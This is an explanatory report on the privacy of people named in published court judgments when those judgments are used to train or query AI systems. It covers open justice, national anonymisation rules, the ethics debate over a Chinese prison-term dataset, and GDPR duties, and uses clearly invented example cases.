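# Privacy of people named in published court judgments when AI systems are trained on them or search them

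## Why judgments name people and how AI systems use them

A court judgment is a judge's written decision in a case and the reasons for it. Most democracies put at least some judgments online, and in many of these countries the judgments include the full names of the two sides and often of witnesses, doctors, relatives and officials. Companies and universities download judgments in large numbers to train language models, build research datasets, and run search tools and chatbots that look up judgments on request. A stranger who asks a chatbot about a person can therefore get an answer drawn from a judgment written years earlier.

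How much this matters to the person depends partly on whether the court removed their name and partly on what kind of AI system uses the text.

### Open justice and the case for names

Courts publish judgments under a principle called open justice, by which they sit and give their reasons in public so that others can check how they use their power. English judges have argued about its limits for over a century. In *Scott v Scott*, decided in 1913, the House of Lords held that a court had no power to hear a marriage annulment in private merely to protect public decency. Sir Geoffrey Vos (2025), in *PMC v Cwm Taf Morgannwg University Health Board*, still treats that decision as the foundation of the principle, and quotes Lord Atkinson's admission that a public hearing is often "painful, humiliating, or deterrent both to parties and witnesses". Atkinson thought the pain worth bearing for the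 sake of impartial justice. Judges therefore knew long before the internet that publicity could hurt people, although Atkinson was thinking of people who sat in the gallery or read a newspaper.

*In re HMP* (Carr, King and Warby, 2025) restates the two main purposes the UK Supreme Court has given for openness: letting the public scrutinise how courts decide cases, and helping it understand how the justice system works. The Council of Europe's *Publication of Judicial Decisions* (2023), a guide for courts and ministries, adds practical goals. Lawyers need access to precedents, the earlier decisions that courts follow in later cases. Judges in different regions decide more alike when they can read one another's judgments, and their decisions tend to improve when outsiders review them.

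Most of that supports publishing the reasoning, with or without names. A lawyer researching how much courts award for a broken wrist doesn't need to know the claimant's name. Names are more useful for scrutiny, because they let a reporter find out whether the judge knew one of the parties, or whether the same landlord has lost a dozen similar cases. Defenders of naming also argue that it deters false claims, since people are less willing to lie when neighbours and colleagues may read the result, and someone who knows the truth can come forward. This is a plausible guess about behaviour, but naming may also deter an honest claimant with an embarrassing injury from suing.

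The other standard reason is the right to a fair trial. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires courts to pronounce judgment publicly, and the European Court of Human Rights held in *Pretto and Others v. Italy* (1983) that publicity protects litigants against justice administered in secret. It also accepted that a state can meet the requirement by depositing the full text in a registry open to everyone. Publishing judgments that name people on a searchable website goes well beyond that minimum.

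Open justice also has limits, as *In re HMP* shows. BBC journalists wanted documents from finished care proceedings about two children so that they could report on a private fostering arrangement that had ended before the court became involved. The judges accepted that the subject was of legitimate public interest but refused the request, holding that the open justice principle does not give outsiders access to private information "for reasons unconnected with examining the work of the courts". Their ruling concerned an unpublished court file, so it does not settle what anyone may do with a judgment that is already online. The National Archives publishes the ruling itself and offers it for download in a machine-readable format meant for developers and data scientists.

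### Who appears in a judgment, and what it reveals

Judgments can name people other than the parties. The Council of Europe guide lists the parties' lawyers, witnesses, experts and any third parties drawn into the case. Judgments can also name judges, victims in criminal cases and children in family cases. Some people named in judgments chose to be involved, such as a claimant who sues or an expert who accepts a fee, but a witness may be under a court order to appear, and a child has no say.

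The layout of a judgment affects how exposed the people named in it are. *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction* (Niklaus, Chalkidis and Stürmer, 2021) describes four parts in a typical Swiss decision: an introduction with the date, judges and parties; the facts; the legal reasoning; and the binding orders. Names in the introduction are easy to find and replace. Those in the facts are harder because the judge writes that part as a narrative.

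Judgments in injury cases often contain medical details. Decisis' *Anonymisation of personal data in written judgments* (2018), an article on Irish practice, cites judgments that describe a claimant's digestive or reproductive problems and the lifetime cost of incontinence pads. A judge can hardly assess damages without such details. In *PMC*, the Court of Appeal replaced the injured child's name with three letters, but the public judgment still contains his year of birth, his diagnosis, the size of the claim and the fact that the press had written about him. These details are indirect identifiers, which identify someone only in combination.

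A judgment can also harm people who are not parties to the case. The Council of Europe's *Privacy and data protection* cites *Z v. Finland* (1997) for the need to balance public judgments against the rights of parties and witnesses. The applicant's husband had been on trial, and the European Court of Human Rights found that a Finnish appeal court had violated her privacy by disclosing her identity and HIV infection in its judgment.

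Four legal terms recur from here on:

- **Personal data** are any information relating to a person who is identified or can be identified. A name counts, and so does "the only dentist in the village", or a lawyer's conduct of a case at work.
- A **controller** is the person or body that decides why and how personal data are processed. A court that publishes a judgment is one; a company that copies the judgment for purposes of its own normally becomes another.
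- **Anonymisation** means changing a text so that nobody in it can be identified by means reasonably likely to be used.
- **Pseudonymisation** means replacing names with codes or initials while identification remains possible with additional information. Most "anonymous" judgments belong here, because the court keeps the original.

### How naming rules differ

Courts that share a commitment to openness have reached opposite conclusions about names.

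| Court system | Names in published judgments | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Parties appear by name. Statute protects complainants in sexual-offence cases, and family judgments about children normally leave names out. | The judge, where anonymity is strictly necessary |
| United States (federal courts) | Parties appear by name. People filing documents must reduce children's names to initials and shorten birth dates and account numbers. | The judge, on a request to litigate under a pseudonym |
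| European Court of Human Rights | Applicants appear by name. | The president of the chamber, usually on a reasoned request |
| EU Court of Justice | In references from national courts, initials have replaced individuals' names since July 2018, and new anonymised cases have had invented names since 2023. In direct actions names mostly stay. | The Court, on request or on its own initiative |
| France | Courts mask the names of individuals who are parties or third parties. Judges and clerks stay named unless there is a risk to safety or privacy. | Statute sets the default; the judge can order further masking |
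| Germany | Courts replace parties' names with letters or initials. Judges usually stay named. | The publishing court, guided by case law |
| Switzerland (Federal Supreme Court) | The court replaces parties' names with letters as a rule. Judges stay named. | The court, under its governing statute |
| China | Most parties appear by name. Courts mask children, crime victims, witnesses, and parties to family and inheritance disputes. | The court, under Supreme People's Court rules of 2016 |
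| Japan (database under the 2025 Act) | A designated body masks names and birth dates. Judges stay named. | That body, under Justice Ministry standards |

A default on naming people only matters for judgments that are made public. Chinese courts have put far fewer judgments online since 2021, and some European states publish only decisions that develop the law.

In England and Wales, the civil courts' procedural rules require a judge to withhold a person's identity if, and only if, this is necessary for the proper administration of justice and to protect someone's interests (Magrath, 2024, *Anonymisation of civil judgments*). The court must then normally publish its order so that outsiders can challenge it. In *PMC*, Vos distinguished a withholding order, which keeps a name out of the proceedings, from a reporting restrictions order, which stops other people from publishing it. A court can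 make both. Vos started from a strong presumption of openness, but he granted the child anonymity and described such claimants as people "whom the court should look to protect". The order applied only from its date, so the media did not have to take down what they had already published. In 2026 the judge in *Emilia Idziak v Merlin Entertainment PLC & Anor* started from the same presumption and refused to anonymise the claimant.

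Family cases follow separate guidance, the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Publication of Judgments Practice Guidance* (2024), which covers disputes about children and about money. The judge first considers whether to publish the judgment, then what anonymisation it needs.

France reverses the English default of naming people in judgments. The handbook *Les institutions judiciaires* describes automatic removal of individuals' first names and surnames before release, and a Council of Europe (2025) presentation on the French system lists pseudonymisation among the conditions for publication. Whether to publish judges' names is still disputed. In June 2026 the National Assembly adopted *Amendement N° 26* (K/Bidi, Castor and colleagues, 2026), which struck an article on masking the names of judges, prosecutors and clerks from a bill then before it.

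Whether a data protection authority can supervise the publication of judgments depends on who publishes them. In the EU, these authorities may not supervise courts "acting in their judicial capacity". The Court of Justice read that phrase broadly in 2022, applying it to a court that had lent case documents to journalists. If a justice ministry or a separate court service publishes the judgments instead, the authority can regulate what happens to the names, according to the Council of Europe guide.

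### Japan's 2025 law

Japan has designed a system for large-scale reuse from the start. In 2024 a Justice Ministry panel called for a database of all rulings in civil and administrative cases, and The Japan Times (2024) reported that the ministry expected analysts to use it to find ways to prevent and resolve disputes. Parliament passed the *Act to Promote the Utilization of Electronic Civil Court Information* in May 2025 (English version by Japanese Law Translation, 2025).

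Under the Act, the Minister of Justice may designate one non-profit corporation nationwide. On request, the Supreme Court gives it electronic judgments that still contain names but omit any passages closed to public inspection. The corporation then deletes names, dates of birth and other identifying details, or replaces them using a method with no regular pattern that could be reversed. It supplies the edited judgments under contract and may refuse an applicant only for a false statement, other wrongdoing or another ground the ministry has specified. According to Chambers' *Enforcement of Judgments 2025* (2025), a guide for practitioners, the database is expected to hold all civil judgments except some categories, such as family court judgments.

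The safeguards apply mainly to the corporation. Its staff face up to a year in prison, a fine of 500,000 yen or both for passing on the removed details for illicit gain. The corporation also may not match its masked texts against other information to identify people. The Act does not ban customers from doing this, so their duties will have to come from the contract or general privacy law. This seems a weak point in an otherwise careful design, since the customers are the ones who will hold other data to match.

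Civil litigation in Japan went fully digital on 21 May 2026, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Introduces Fully Digital Civil Litigation System* (2026). Civil judgments are therefore now electronic from the start. The provisions on the corporation's work must take effect by the end of May 2027.

### Training and querying

AI developers use judgments in two ways, and the consequences for a named person differ.

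The first use is training. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, a program feeds the model text, has it predict each next fragment, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. The trained model contains no file for any particular case, and it still works if the developer deletes every judgment. However, it may retain some wording and facts in a form that users can extract, which researchers call memorisation.

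The second use is querying, which does not change the model's parameters. When a user asks a question, a search component finds passages in a collection of judgments, and software adds them to the model's input. The model then writes its answer from those passages. This is usually called retrieval-augmented generation. Any name in the answer can come directly from a retrieved judgment.

If a court masks a name in its online copy of a judgment five years late, a system that searches judgments will pick up the masked version when it refreshes its collection. A model trained on the old text will not change until its developer intervenes. Searching is much better than training for finding an obscure person, because a search engine can find a name that appears once in one judgment, while a model trained on a single mention among billions of words may retain nothing usable. Many products combine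 both methods, and users often cannot tell which one produced a name.

Some models trained on judgments classify cases rather than generate text. Niklaus and colleagues trained models to predict, from the facts section alone, whether the Swiss Federal Supreme Court would approve or dismiss a request. The best one scored about 68 to 70 per cent in German and French, on a measure that gives both outcomes equal weight. Such a model outputs only one of two labels, so it cannot reveal details about the people in the cases, even if its parameters have absorbed them. But anyone can download the dataset and use it to train a model that generates text.

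### One judgment, from court to chatbot

In an invented case, Nora Halvick, a warehouse supervisor, sues her employer in the High Court in London over a back injury. She loses, and the judge finds that she exaggerated her symptoms. A colleague, Tom Ardley, gives evidence about the accident, and the judge mentions Ardley's treatment for alcohol dependence when explaining why his memory was unreliable. Nobody asks for anonymity, so both names stay in the judgment.

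According to The Transparency Project, a judge who decides to publish a judgment sends the approved text to The National Archives and a copy to BAILII, a charity that provides free legal information. The National Archives' *Find Case Law*, an account of its online judgment service's first year, describes the service's aim as archiving judgments permanently and enabling their reuse as data. Halvick's name is now public for a good reason, which is to let people check what the judge did. Whether that reason also justifies secondary use, meaning use for some other purpose, is an ethical question before it is a legal one. The question is even harder in Ardley's case, because he never brought a claim.

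A commercial publisher copies the text into a legal database, adds a summary and links it to related cases. Lawyers can now find it by topic, and anyone with a subscription can search for "Halvick". From this point, licences and technical limits determine who may have bulk access, which means downloading many judgments at once by machine.

A university team builds a research dataset by downloading several thousand injury cases, including Ms Halvick's. A Swiss project shows how far such copies can spread. Niklaus and colleagues took decisions from a search platform, cut them from 157,399 to 85,268, and posted the result on two public repositories. The university needs to know which research rules apply to it. If the team runs masking software, the program may remove every "Ms Halvick" but leave "the only woman supervising the night shift at the Tilbury depot", from which a former colleague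 could identify her.

Then the Court of Appeal overturns the finding that she exaggerated. The Council of Europe guide recommends that databases clearly mark overturned decisions and link them to the later ruling. The National Archives can publish the appeal judgment, and the commercial publisher can add a warning, but the researchers' copy dates from the month before, so it includes the overturned finding without the correction.

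A company trains a language model on the dataset and much other data. The company needs a lawful basis for processing personal data about Halvick and about Ardley's health, and European law protects health data more strictly. If Halvick asks the company to remove her data, its engineers have to find out whether the model retains anything about her and, if so, whether they can remove it without retraining.

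Two years later, a landlord asks a chatbot whether Nora Halvick would make a reliable tenant. *Licensing of Reuse of Judgments* (Baste, Esayas and Langford, 2024) lists landlords, employers and credit agencies among the likely customers for profiles built from court decisions. If the chatbot relies on its training alone, it may produce nothing about her, repeat the overturned finding, or attribute someone else's drinking problem to her. If it searches, it may find both judgments and accurately describe a back injury that has no bearing on whether she pays her rent. She may never learn that anyone asked. If she does, she could complain about the court, the publisher, the university or the company behind the chatbot, each of which made its own decision to pass her name along.

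## Does publication make reuse ethically permissible?

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, have argued about whether publication makes reuse ethical since 2019, when a conference paper used Chinese criminal cases to predict prison sentences. Some think that researchers may use any judgment that is open to the public. Others think publication permits much less, because the people in the judgment never chose to have their information used as data.

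### The prison-term dataset

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Charge-Based Prison Term Prediction with Deep Gating Network*, built a model to predict a defendant's prison term for each charge from the prosecution's accusation and the list of charges. They collected 238,749 cases from the website where China's Supreme People's Court publishes judgments, and used a script to extract the charges and actual terms from the result of each judgment. The cases cover 157 kinds of charge and terms from one month to 20 years. The team, four of whose five members worked for a Beijing company, put the dataset on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

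One printed example, about a man who quarrelled with another in a bar and later bit a police officer, gives the date and both men's surnames but replaces their first names with placeholders. The best model predicted a sentence within 20 per cent of the real one for about 43 per cent of charges and matched it exactly for 9 per cent.

In their ethics section, Chen and colleagues discussed bias against social groups and the danger that judges would rely too heavily on a model. They recommended using their own model only to check a sentence that a judge had already decided. They did not discuss privacy, and they mentioned names only as rare words that might interfere with the predictions.

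Leins, Lau and Baldwin (2020), in *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death*, used the paper as a test case for deciding what the field should publish. They took their questions from two existing proposals for documenting datasets. The answers that bear on privacy were these:

- **Did anyone tell the people in the data?** Chen and colleagues mention no contact with defendants or court officials.
- **Did anyone review the ethics?** They mention no review.
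- **Could the data expose people to harm?** Yes, because the defendants are identifiable and the data concern legal action against them.
- **Did the defendants get any guarantee of privacy?** Only the removal of their first names.
- **Could some groups suffer more?** A surname and a place might together identify someone from an ethnic minority or a thinly populated area.
- **Will anyone update the data?** A court may later annul a conviction that the dataset preserves in its original form.

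Leins and colleagues found "ethical naivety and insensitivity" in the paper, though they said they did not want to shame its authors. The conference had given its reviewers no ethical rules to apply. Leins and colleagues also doubted that the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main scholarly body, should act as a gatekeeper. Their firmest proposal was that anyone who publishes a new dataset should attach a statement answering questions like these.

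Two of the answers Chen and colleagues give are weaker than they look. Chinese courts mask a name by keeping the surname and replacing the rest, so the courts may have removed the first names before the researchers obtained the judgments. Chen and colleagues do not say whether this happened. Nobody tested how many defendants a reader could identify. Tens of millions of people share the most common Chinese surnames, so a surname and a theft charge would identify nobody in a large city, but a surname combined with a date and an unusual detail, such as a police officer being bitten, might identify someone.

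### The argument from academic freedom

In *On the Ethical Limits of Natural Language Processing on Legal Text*, Tsarapatsanis and Aletras (2021) defended the research. Aletras had an interest in the outcome because he had earlier helped build a dataset of European human rights judgments. Leins and colleagues had also discussed that dataset, though more favorably.

They start from academic freedom, which they define as scholars' freedom to choose their topics and standards without undue outside pressure. It covers anyone who does research to discover the truth, including company employees. One justification is that free inquiry produces better knowledge. Another is that directing researchers' inquiries disrespects them, whatever the results, much as censoring a painter would disrespect the painter. Either way, they argue, an ethical assessment should begin by presuming that the research may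 go ahead. Opponents can rebut this presumption, but they carry the burden of proof and must show that the harm is significantly probable, not merely imaginable.

This argument is serious because almost any study of court decisions could hurt somebody under some chain of events. If a committee could block a study just by imagining such a chain, it could block research into racial disparities in sentencing as easily as research into predicting sentences, and the courts would benefit most from the lack of scrutiny.

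Courts had already put these judgments online, and researchers are not responsible for that. Tsarapatsanis and Aletras say that any interference with the defendants' privacy came mainly from the public database, and that copying from it for research adds little to that interference. They also point out that public trials protect people from secret punishment, and that this protection matters most in countries where people have less reason to trust the judges.

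Their last argument is that countries disagree about privacy. The EU and Australia protect personal data strictly, even when the data are public, while many other states do not. Researchers in Europe must obey European law, but a European standard has no obvious authority over a researcher in Singapore or a dataset made in Beijing. They also warn against "moralism", by which they mean holding research to ethical demands well beyond the law and the basic duty not to harm others.

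Tsarapatsanis and Aletras say explicitly that academic freedom does not win by default. They think it wins here.

### Whether a dataset adds risk

Part of the defence rests on a mistake about which courts decided the cases. Tsarapatsanis and Aletras treat them as rulings of a supreme court, which are final, and conclude that there is practically no chance of a case reopening and the dataset influencing the judge. But the Supreme People's Court only published these judgments. Its website carries judgments from courts at every level, and a supreme court would not try a quarter of a million cases of theft and brawling. Xiao, Zhong and colleagues (2018), whose work Chen and colleagues followed, describe the even larger collection of 2.6 million criminal cases in *CAIL2018* as "published by" the court. Leins and colleagues made the same mistake in writing that no appeal was possible. Correcting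 it strengthens Leins and colleagues' argument, because a higher court is more likely to overturn a local court's conviction than a supreme court is to reverse itself.

The defence also considers too few kinds of harm. A biased judge in a reopened case could harm a defendant, but an employer or neighbour who recognises the defendant is more likely to. No one in the dispute, including Leins and colleagues, named a person whom the dataset had hurt, but this is weak evidence of safety because the people affected would seldom find out why they had lost a job offer. A one in 100,000 risk of serious harm would seem negligible for any one defendant, but if each of 238,749 defendants faced it, two or three would be expected to suffer that harm.

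The judgments were already online, so the dataset probably doesn't make things worse at first when a neighbour is curious about one man. The court's website is easier to search and shows most parties' full names, while the dataset has only surnames. Tsarapatsanis and Aletras are right on that comparison.

When a court corrects, masks or removes a judgment, the copies on GitHub and elsewhere stay as they were. The researchers' version may then be the only place where the public can still read about an annulled conviction, and it makes little sense to keep blaming the court for that. Chen and colleagues also added to each accusation a short record of the charges and the prison term in months. These records make thousands of cases easy to sort, which would help someone compiling a blacklist as much as it helps a researcher.

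The presumption in favour of research is easier to defend than one in favour of releasing the data to everyone. Researchers who must apply for a copy can still choose their topic, methods and conclusions. Checking one another's results would take longer, but that is a small drawback. The burden of proof about identifiability also looks misplaced, because researchers hold the data and could try to identify a sample of defendants in an afternoon, whereas the defendants don't know the dataset exists.

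Despite the lack of global agreement, one can criticise this dataset without relying on European law. Chinese court rules already required masking for children, crime victims and witnesses, so publication could go too far even by local norms. In August 2021 China also passed a general privacy law, which allows others to process lawfully published personal information within a reasonable scope, but lets the person refuse and requires consent where the effect on their rights is major. In NLP, the Association for Computational Linguistics had adopted the code of ethics of the ACM, a professional body for computing, under which members should respect privacy. Tsarapatsanis and Aletras regard that code as leaning towards the strict minority view. They may be right, but a scholarly association can hold its members to a higher standard than the weakest national law.

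### Practical obscurity

The U.S. Supreme Court faced a similar problem in 1989, before the web existed, in *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee*. A television reporter and a press-freedom group had asked the FBI for the "rap sheets" of four members of one family, which listed their arrests, charges and convictions. The FBI released three of the sheets after the men they described had died, but refused to release the fourth. The requesters argued that the surviving man had almost no privacy left to lose, because every public entry on his sheet was already on file in some courthouse or police station.

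The Court disagreed. It saw "a vast difference" between what someone might find after "a diligent search of courthouse files" around the country and a computerised summary kept in one place. The government called what the man stood to lose practical obscurity, the protection people had when a public record existed but was hard to find and combine with others. The justices added that a computer stores information that people would otherwise have forgotten long before the subject turned 80, when the FBI threw the sheets away.

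The Court also reasoned that Congress had passed the freedom of information law so that citizens could see what their government was doing, and that a private person's rap sheet reveals almost nothing about that. If the reporter could have it, so could the man's prospective employers, landlords and lenders. In an earlier case about cadets disciplined at a military academy, the Court had let law students see case summaries without the names, because the names were irrelevant to how the academy ran its honour code. The same reasoning applies to much research on judgments.

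The ruling has narrow legal force because it interprets one statute about the records of federal agencies. The Court carefully separated that from the constitutional question, on which it had held in 1975 that a state could not punish the publication of a dead rape victim's name taken from public records. Under the statute, a requester's reasons are irrelevant, so a reporter investigating corruption has the same right to a record as a nosy neighbour. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee For Freedom of the Press*, Justices Blackmun and Brennan agreed with the result but objected to a categorical rule. Such a rule covers even the rap sheet of a politician convicted of fraud. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which lost the case, has criticised the idea that information can be both public and "practically obscure".

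Practical obscurity only partly supports critics of judgment datasets. The Chinese judgments were on one searchable website before Chen and colleagues copied them, so they had already lost most of their obscurity. A researcher who gathers decisions from hundreds of local courts whose search tools are poor removes much more of it. Hood and Nissenbaum (2013) write in *Information Flows in Online Court Records* that paper court files were hard to spread, obtain and search, and easier to erase, which limited their use. A chatbot removes another obstacle, the need to read the judgment. A landlord who would never work through 40 pages about a back injury can ask for the parts that make a tenant look unreliable.

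### Testing three uses by their context

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity offers a more exact way to compare such uses. It holds that privacy is respected when information flows according to the norms of the setting it came from. The theory describes a flow by its sender, recipient, subject, type of information and the condition on which the information passes. A change in any of the five can break the norms, even if the information stays the same.

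Conley, Datta, Nissenbaum and Sharma applied the theory to court files in *Sustaining Privacy and Open Justice in the Transition to Online Court Records* (2012). They argued that moving records from a courthouse to the internet changes the flow of information so much that courts must rewrite their rules on what goes into a record and who can see it. On this view, the fact that paper records were already open to the public is not enough to justify online access.

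The case of Nora Halvick, the invented warehouse supervisor, and her colleague Tom Ardley shows how the test applies to three uses of one judgment.

| | Journalist's reading | Research dataset | Tenant-screening tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The court | A university, from its own copy | A company that has combined several copies |
| Recipient | A reporter, then the public | Anyone who can download it | A landlord |
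| Subject | The judge, the employer, Halvick and Ardley | Everyone named in thousands of cases | Halvick, as an applicant for a flat |
| Type of information | Evidence and reasons in one dispute | The same text, plus labels for sorting | An extract or score about her character |
| Condition | Open access, so that people can check the court | Terms of use, if the university sets any | Payment, often without her knowledge |

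The journalist's reading barely departs from the old norms. Courts opened hearings to the public so that people could watch and report on them, and asking whether the judge treated Halvick fairly serves that purpose. Ardley's treatment for alcohol dependence is more sensitive, but a reporter can say that a witness was unreliable without naming him or mentioning his illness.

The dataset changes the sender, the recipient and the condition under which the information is shared. Many of the new recipients have no interest in the case and may live in other countries. Nissenbaum's theory allows a new flow of information if it serves the purposes of the original setting at least as well as the old one did. A study of whether judges disbelieve women with back pain more often than men would serve a court's purposes well. A dataset released without terms of use is harder to justify because it also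 permits uses unrelated to courts.

The tenant-screening tool uses the judgment in a setting that differs from the original in every respect. A landlord treats an overturned finding about a back injury as evidence of whether an applicant will pay rent. It doesn't matter much that every word came from a lawful public source.

Critics can resist this conclusion by describing the original norm differently. English law generally lets people repeat what they heard in open court to anyone and for any purpose. If that is the norm, the screening tool doesn't violate it. Defenders of the conclusion can reply that people accepted such a broad rule when distance, effort and forgetting kept its effects small. The two sides therefore disagree about what the original norm allowed, and the theory can't settle that alone. It does show that "public" describes who may see something and leaves open what they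 may fairly do with it.

### Surveys of public attitudes

Nissenbaum and Kirsten Martin tested whether ordinary people think this way. Their summary appears in *Privacy Papers for Policymakers 2016* (2017), a digest from the Future of Privacy Forum, a US think tank. They gave respondents short scenarios and asked whether each use of information was appropriate, varying whom the information was about, who received it (a bank, employer or friend, for example) and where it came from. The scenarios involved kinds of information common in public records: voter registration, marital status, property ownership and criminal standing.

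Respondents judged it wrong to look up someone's marital status in some circumstances, even though they thought it was easy to find. Their judgments depended on the source even when they knew that the information was in public records, and they considered it inappropriate to get it from a data broker in every scenario. Respondents under 35 were more critical than older ones of using brokers and online government records instead of asking the person directly.

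*How public should public records be?* (2012) reports an earlier University of Washington survey on property records and political donations. About 2 per cent of respondents suggested expanding online access to these records, and about 1 per cent wanted to abolish it. Others wanted to keep the records but remove some details, such as names in property records.

These surveys suggest that people don't stop caring about privacy once a fact is public. They are much weaker evidence about attitudes to AI, because neither covered the text of judgments or the training of a model, and both predate chatbots. A data broker selling a profile is also less sympathetic than a university studying sentencing, so hostility to the broker is little evidence of hostility to the university. Public opinion can't settle whether reuse is ethical, since a majority might support exposing every convicted thief even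 if that were wrong.

### Consent and rehabilitation

Most people in judgments did not meaningfully consent to being there. As the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Public Records on the Internet* points out, people who give personal information to courts and government agencies usually have no choice. A defendant cannot decline to be prosecuted. A claimant such as Halvick chooses to sue, but her alternative may be to go uncompensated for an injury that someone else caused.

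Still, consent is a poor general test for reuse. Open justice has never depended on it, and requiring it would let a fraudster or a negligent hospital opt out of every study. Nor could anyone contact 238,749 defendants. But without consent, reusers cannot claim that people accepted the risk, so they owe those people more care. A research team could post a public notice and offer a way to object with little effort.

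Reuse can also hinder rehabilitation, a different problem because the information may be true. In *Chasing a Clean Slate*, Lageson and Corda (2024) trace US policy on expungement, the legal clearing of a criminal record, from the 1950s to the 2020s. They find that early policies treated privacy as a key to rehabilitation, because people find it easier to build a law-abiding life if employers and neighbours cannot keep returning to the offence. A dataset that holds an old conviction indefinitely makes this harder, and a court's expungement does not erase the copies. *Crime Data, the Internet, and Free Speech* describes a cruder version of the problem in the United States, where websites spread mug shots and court documents that people once had to visit a courthouse to see. Some of these records are wrong or concern dismissed charges.

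A school hiring a caretaker has a strong interest in knowing about some convictions, and no one has a right to make others forget their whole past. But official checks already exist for many such jobs, and they can apply time limits and corrections that a language model cannot. The school's interest supports a good system of checks, but it doesn't justify letting every landlord search the full text of every judgment.

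### Victims, witnesses and poorer people

Victims and witnesses have the strongest claim to protection, since the court is usually examining someone else's conduct. In June 2005 Maryland's highest court ordered that information available on paper at courthouses also be put online. *Electronic Access to Court Records* (2007) describes how prosecutors and victims' advocates protested, fearing that this would make intimidation easier. One prosecutor contrasted searching on a computer with going to a courthouse and dealing with people face to face. These were predictions, and easier access does not prove that more threats followed. The fear is still sensible, because people can search online without appearing in person.

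A dataset about defendants also contains details about victims. Accusations describe injuries, thefts and assaults, and Leins and colleagues warned that the Chinese cases could include disturbing details about victims. Masking only the defendant's name would not protect a victim whose relatives recognise the events.

Publication also exposes some people more than others. Poorer people are more likely to end up in court through evictions, debts and prosecutions, while a wealthy company can often settle a dispute or take it to private arbitration, which produces no public judgment. Training data drawn from judgments therefore contains much more about some people's troubles than others'. Lageson, Webster and Sandoval, who studied how US agencies put criminal records online, distinguish watching the state from watching individuals. Judgments published to let the public watch the state can end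 up being used to watch individuals, disproportionately those with little money to correct a mistake.

Strahilevitz, a law professor at the University of Chicago, draws nearly the opposite conclusion about discrimination. He relies on economic studies which found that employers who want to avoid applicants with criminal records use race and gender as substitutes when they cannot see accurate criminal histories. Hiding the records may therefore hurt people who have none. This is a serious objection to defending privacy on behalf of poorer or minority groups.

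But his argument works best for complete and accurate records, and published judgments are neither. Many convictions never lead to an online judgment, so finding nothing in a search does not show that someone has a clean history, and a suspicious employer has no reason to stop guessing. A search may return an overturned decision or a case about someone else with the same name. Judgments also name many people who did nothing wrong, such as Ardley, and exposing them does nothing to reduce discrimination.

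### What the public gains, and whether it needs the names

The case for reuse is strongest when research shows how courts behave. Large collections of judgments can show whether similar offenders get different sentences in neighbouring towns, or whether certain judges reject nearly every asylum claim. Tsarapatsanis and Aletras also hope that legal NLP will make justice easier to obtain. A tool that finds the right precedent for someone without a lawyer would be a real gain. The benefit of predicting prison terms is less clear. A model that is exactly right on 9 per cent of charges could perhaps flag odd sentences for review, but a court that relied on it would repeat past practice, including its biases, a danger Chen and colleagues acknowledged.

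Even a valuable project may not need to identify anyone. One model gained nothing obvious from surnames, which its developers had listed among the possible sources of interference. Swiss researchers were able to predict court outcomes from decisions that mostly have letters in place of the parties' names. In an older article in the *Ottawa Law Review*, Bailey and Burkell similarly argue that open public access to the personal details of parties and witnesses threatens privacy without contributing much to transparency or access to justice. They propose making those details somewhat harder to reach again.

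Some research needs identities or a substitute for them. A researcher counting the eviction cases one landlord has brought must link that landlord across cases. Often it is enough to replace the name with a consistent code, such as "Landlord 417", and have a trusted team keep the key. But an inquiry into one powerful person's conduct requires the name. Investigative reporters and scholars of judicial corruption have a good claim to such names, and a rule that removed every name from every copy would obstruct their work.

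Software that removes names makes mistakes, masking can damage a text, and the remaining details may still identify someone. Using a coded dataset also doesn't resolve every objection to sentence prediction, which would be worrying even if the defendants were perfectly anonymous. But where names add nothing to the research, academic freedom is no reason to keep them, because leaving them out doesn't limit what researchers can ask or find.

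The dispute remains unresolved, and work on predicting Chinese prison sentences has continued. *A Survey on Legal Judgment Prediction* (2022) lists the dataset from Chen and colleagues among the resources for predicting prison terms. According to *The Judge Variable* (2025), the dominant approach to criminal cases is now to predict the relevant law, the charge and the sentence, using millions of Chinese judgments. Some dataset builders have chosen a middle course by restricting access. Researchers must apply to use the Cambridge Law Corpus, for example. *The Judge Variable* challenges models that ignore who the judge was. Research that takes the judge into account must tell judges apart, but it can use a code for each judge and does not need the litigants' names.

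## What the GDPR requires before published judgments are used for training

In the EU, anyone who trains a model on judgments that name people must comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The regulation covers information about identifiable people and makes no general exception for information that is already public. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, settled this point in 2008 under an earlier law. A Finnish company had collected and published the incomes of about 1.2 million people, using tax records that anyone could consult. The court held that data protection law still applied, because exempting published information would deprive the law of much of its effect.

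The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which national data protection authorities agree on how to apply the GDPR, has dealt with AI training twice. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB (2024) explained how authorities should assess AI models. *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (EDPB, 2026) cover scraping, the automated copying of websites, in more detail. These guidelines are still a draft. The EDPB adopted them on 7 July 2026 for a public consultation that closed on 30 October, and in mid-November its website still offered only version 1.

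The draft covers only private entities that scrape data to train generative AI. It does not cover public bodies such as a public university or a justice ministry, brokers who scrape only to supply datasets to others, or organisations that reuse their own data, such as a legal publisher training on its case database. The GDPR still applies to all of them. The United Kingdom has its own version of the GDPR, with largely the same articles, but EDPB guidance does not bind anyone there.

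This section applies each requirement to an invented company, Fennick Legal. The company is based in an EU country whose courts publish criminal judgments with names included. It scrapes 200,000 of these judgments to train an AI assistant that helps defence lawyers draft submissions. In one of them, from 2015, a court convicted a bus driver, Marek Toller, of assaulting a passenger. The judgment names the passenger and quotes a psychiatric report on Toller. An appeal court acquitted him in 2017.

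### Controller and purpose

Fennick is a controller because it decides why and how to use the judgments. If it hired a contractor to scrape them on its written instructions, Fennick would still be the controller, and the contractor would be a processor acting on its behalf. If Fennick instead downloaded a collection that another company had scraped for its own purposes, the EDPB would treat each company as responsible for its own processing. Two companies that choose the sources and purposes together are joint controllers. Lawyers largely agree on these points. Fennick is responsible for its own copy of the judgments, though not for the court's decision to publish them.

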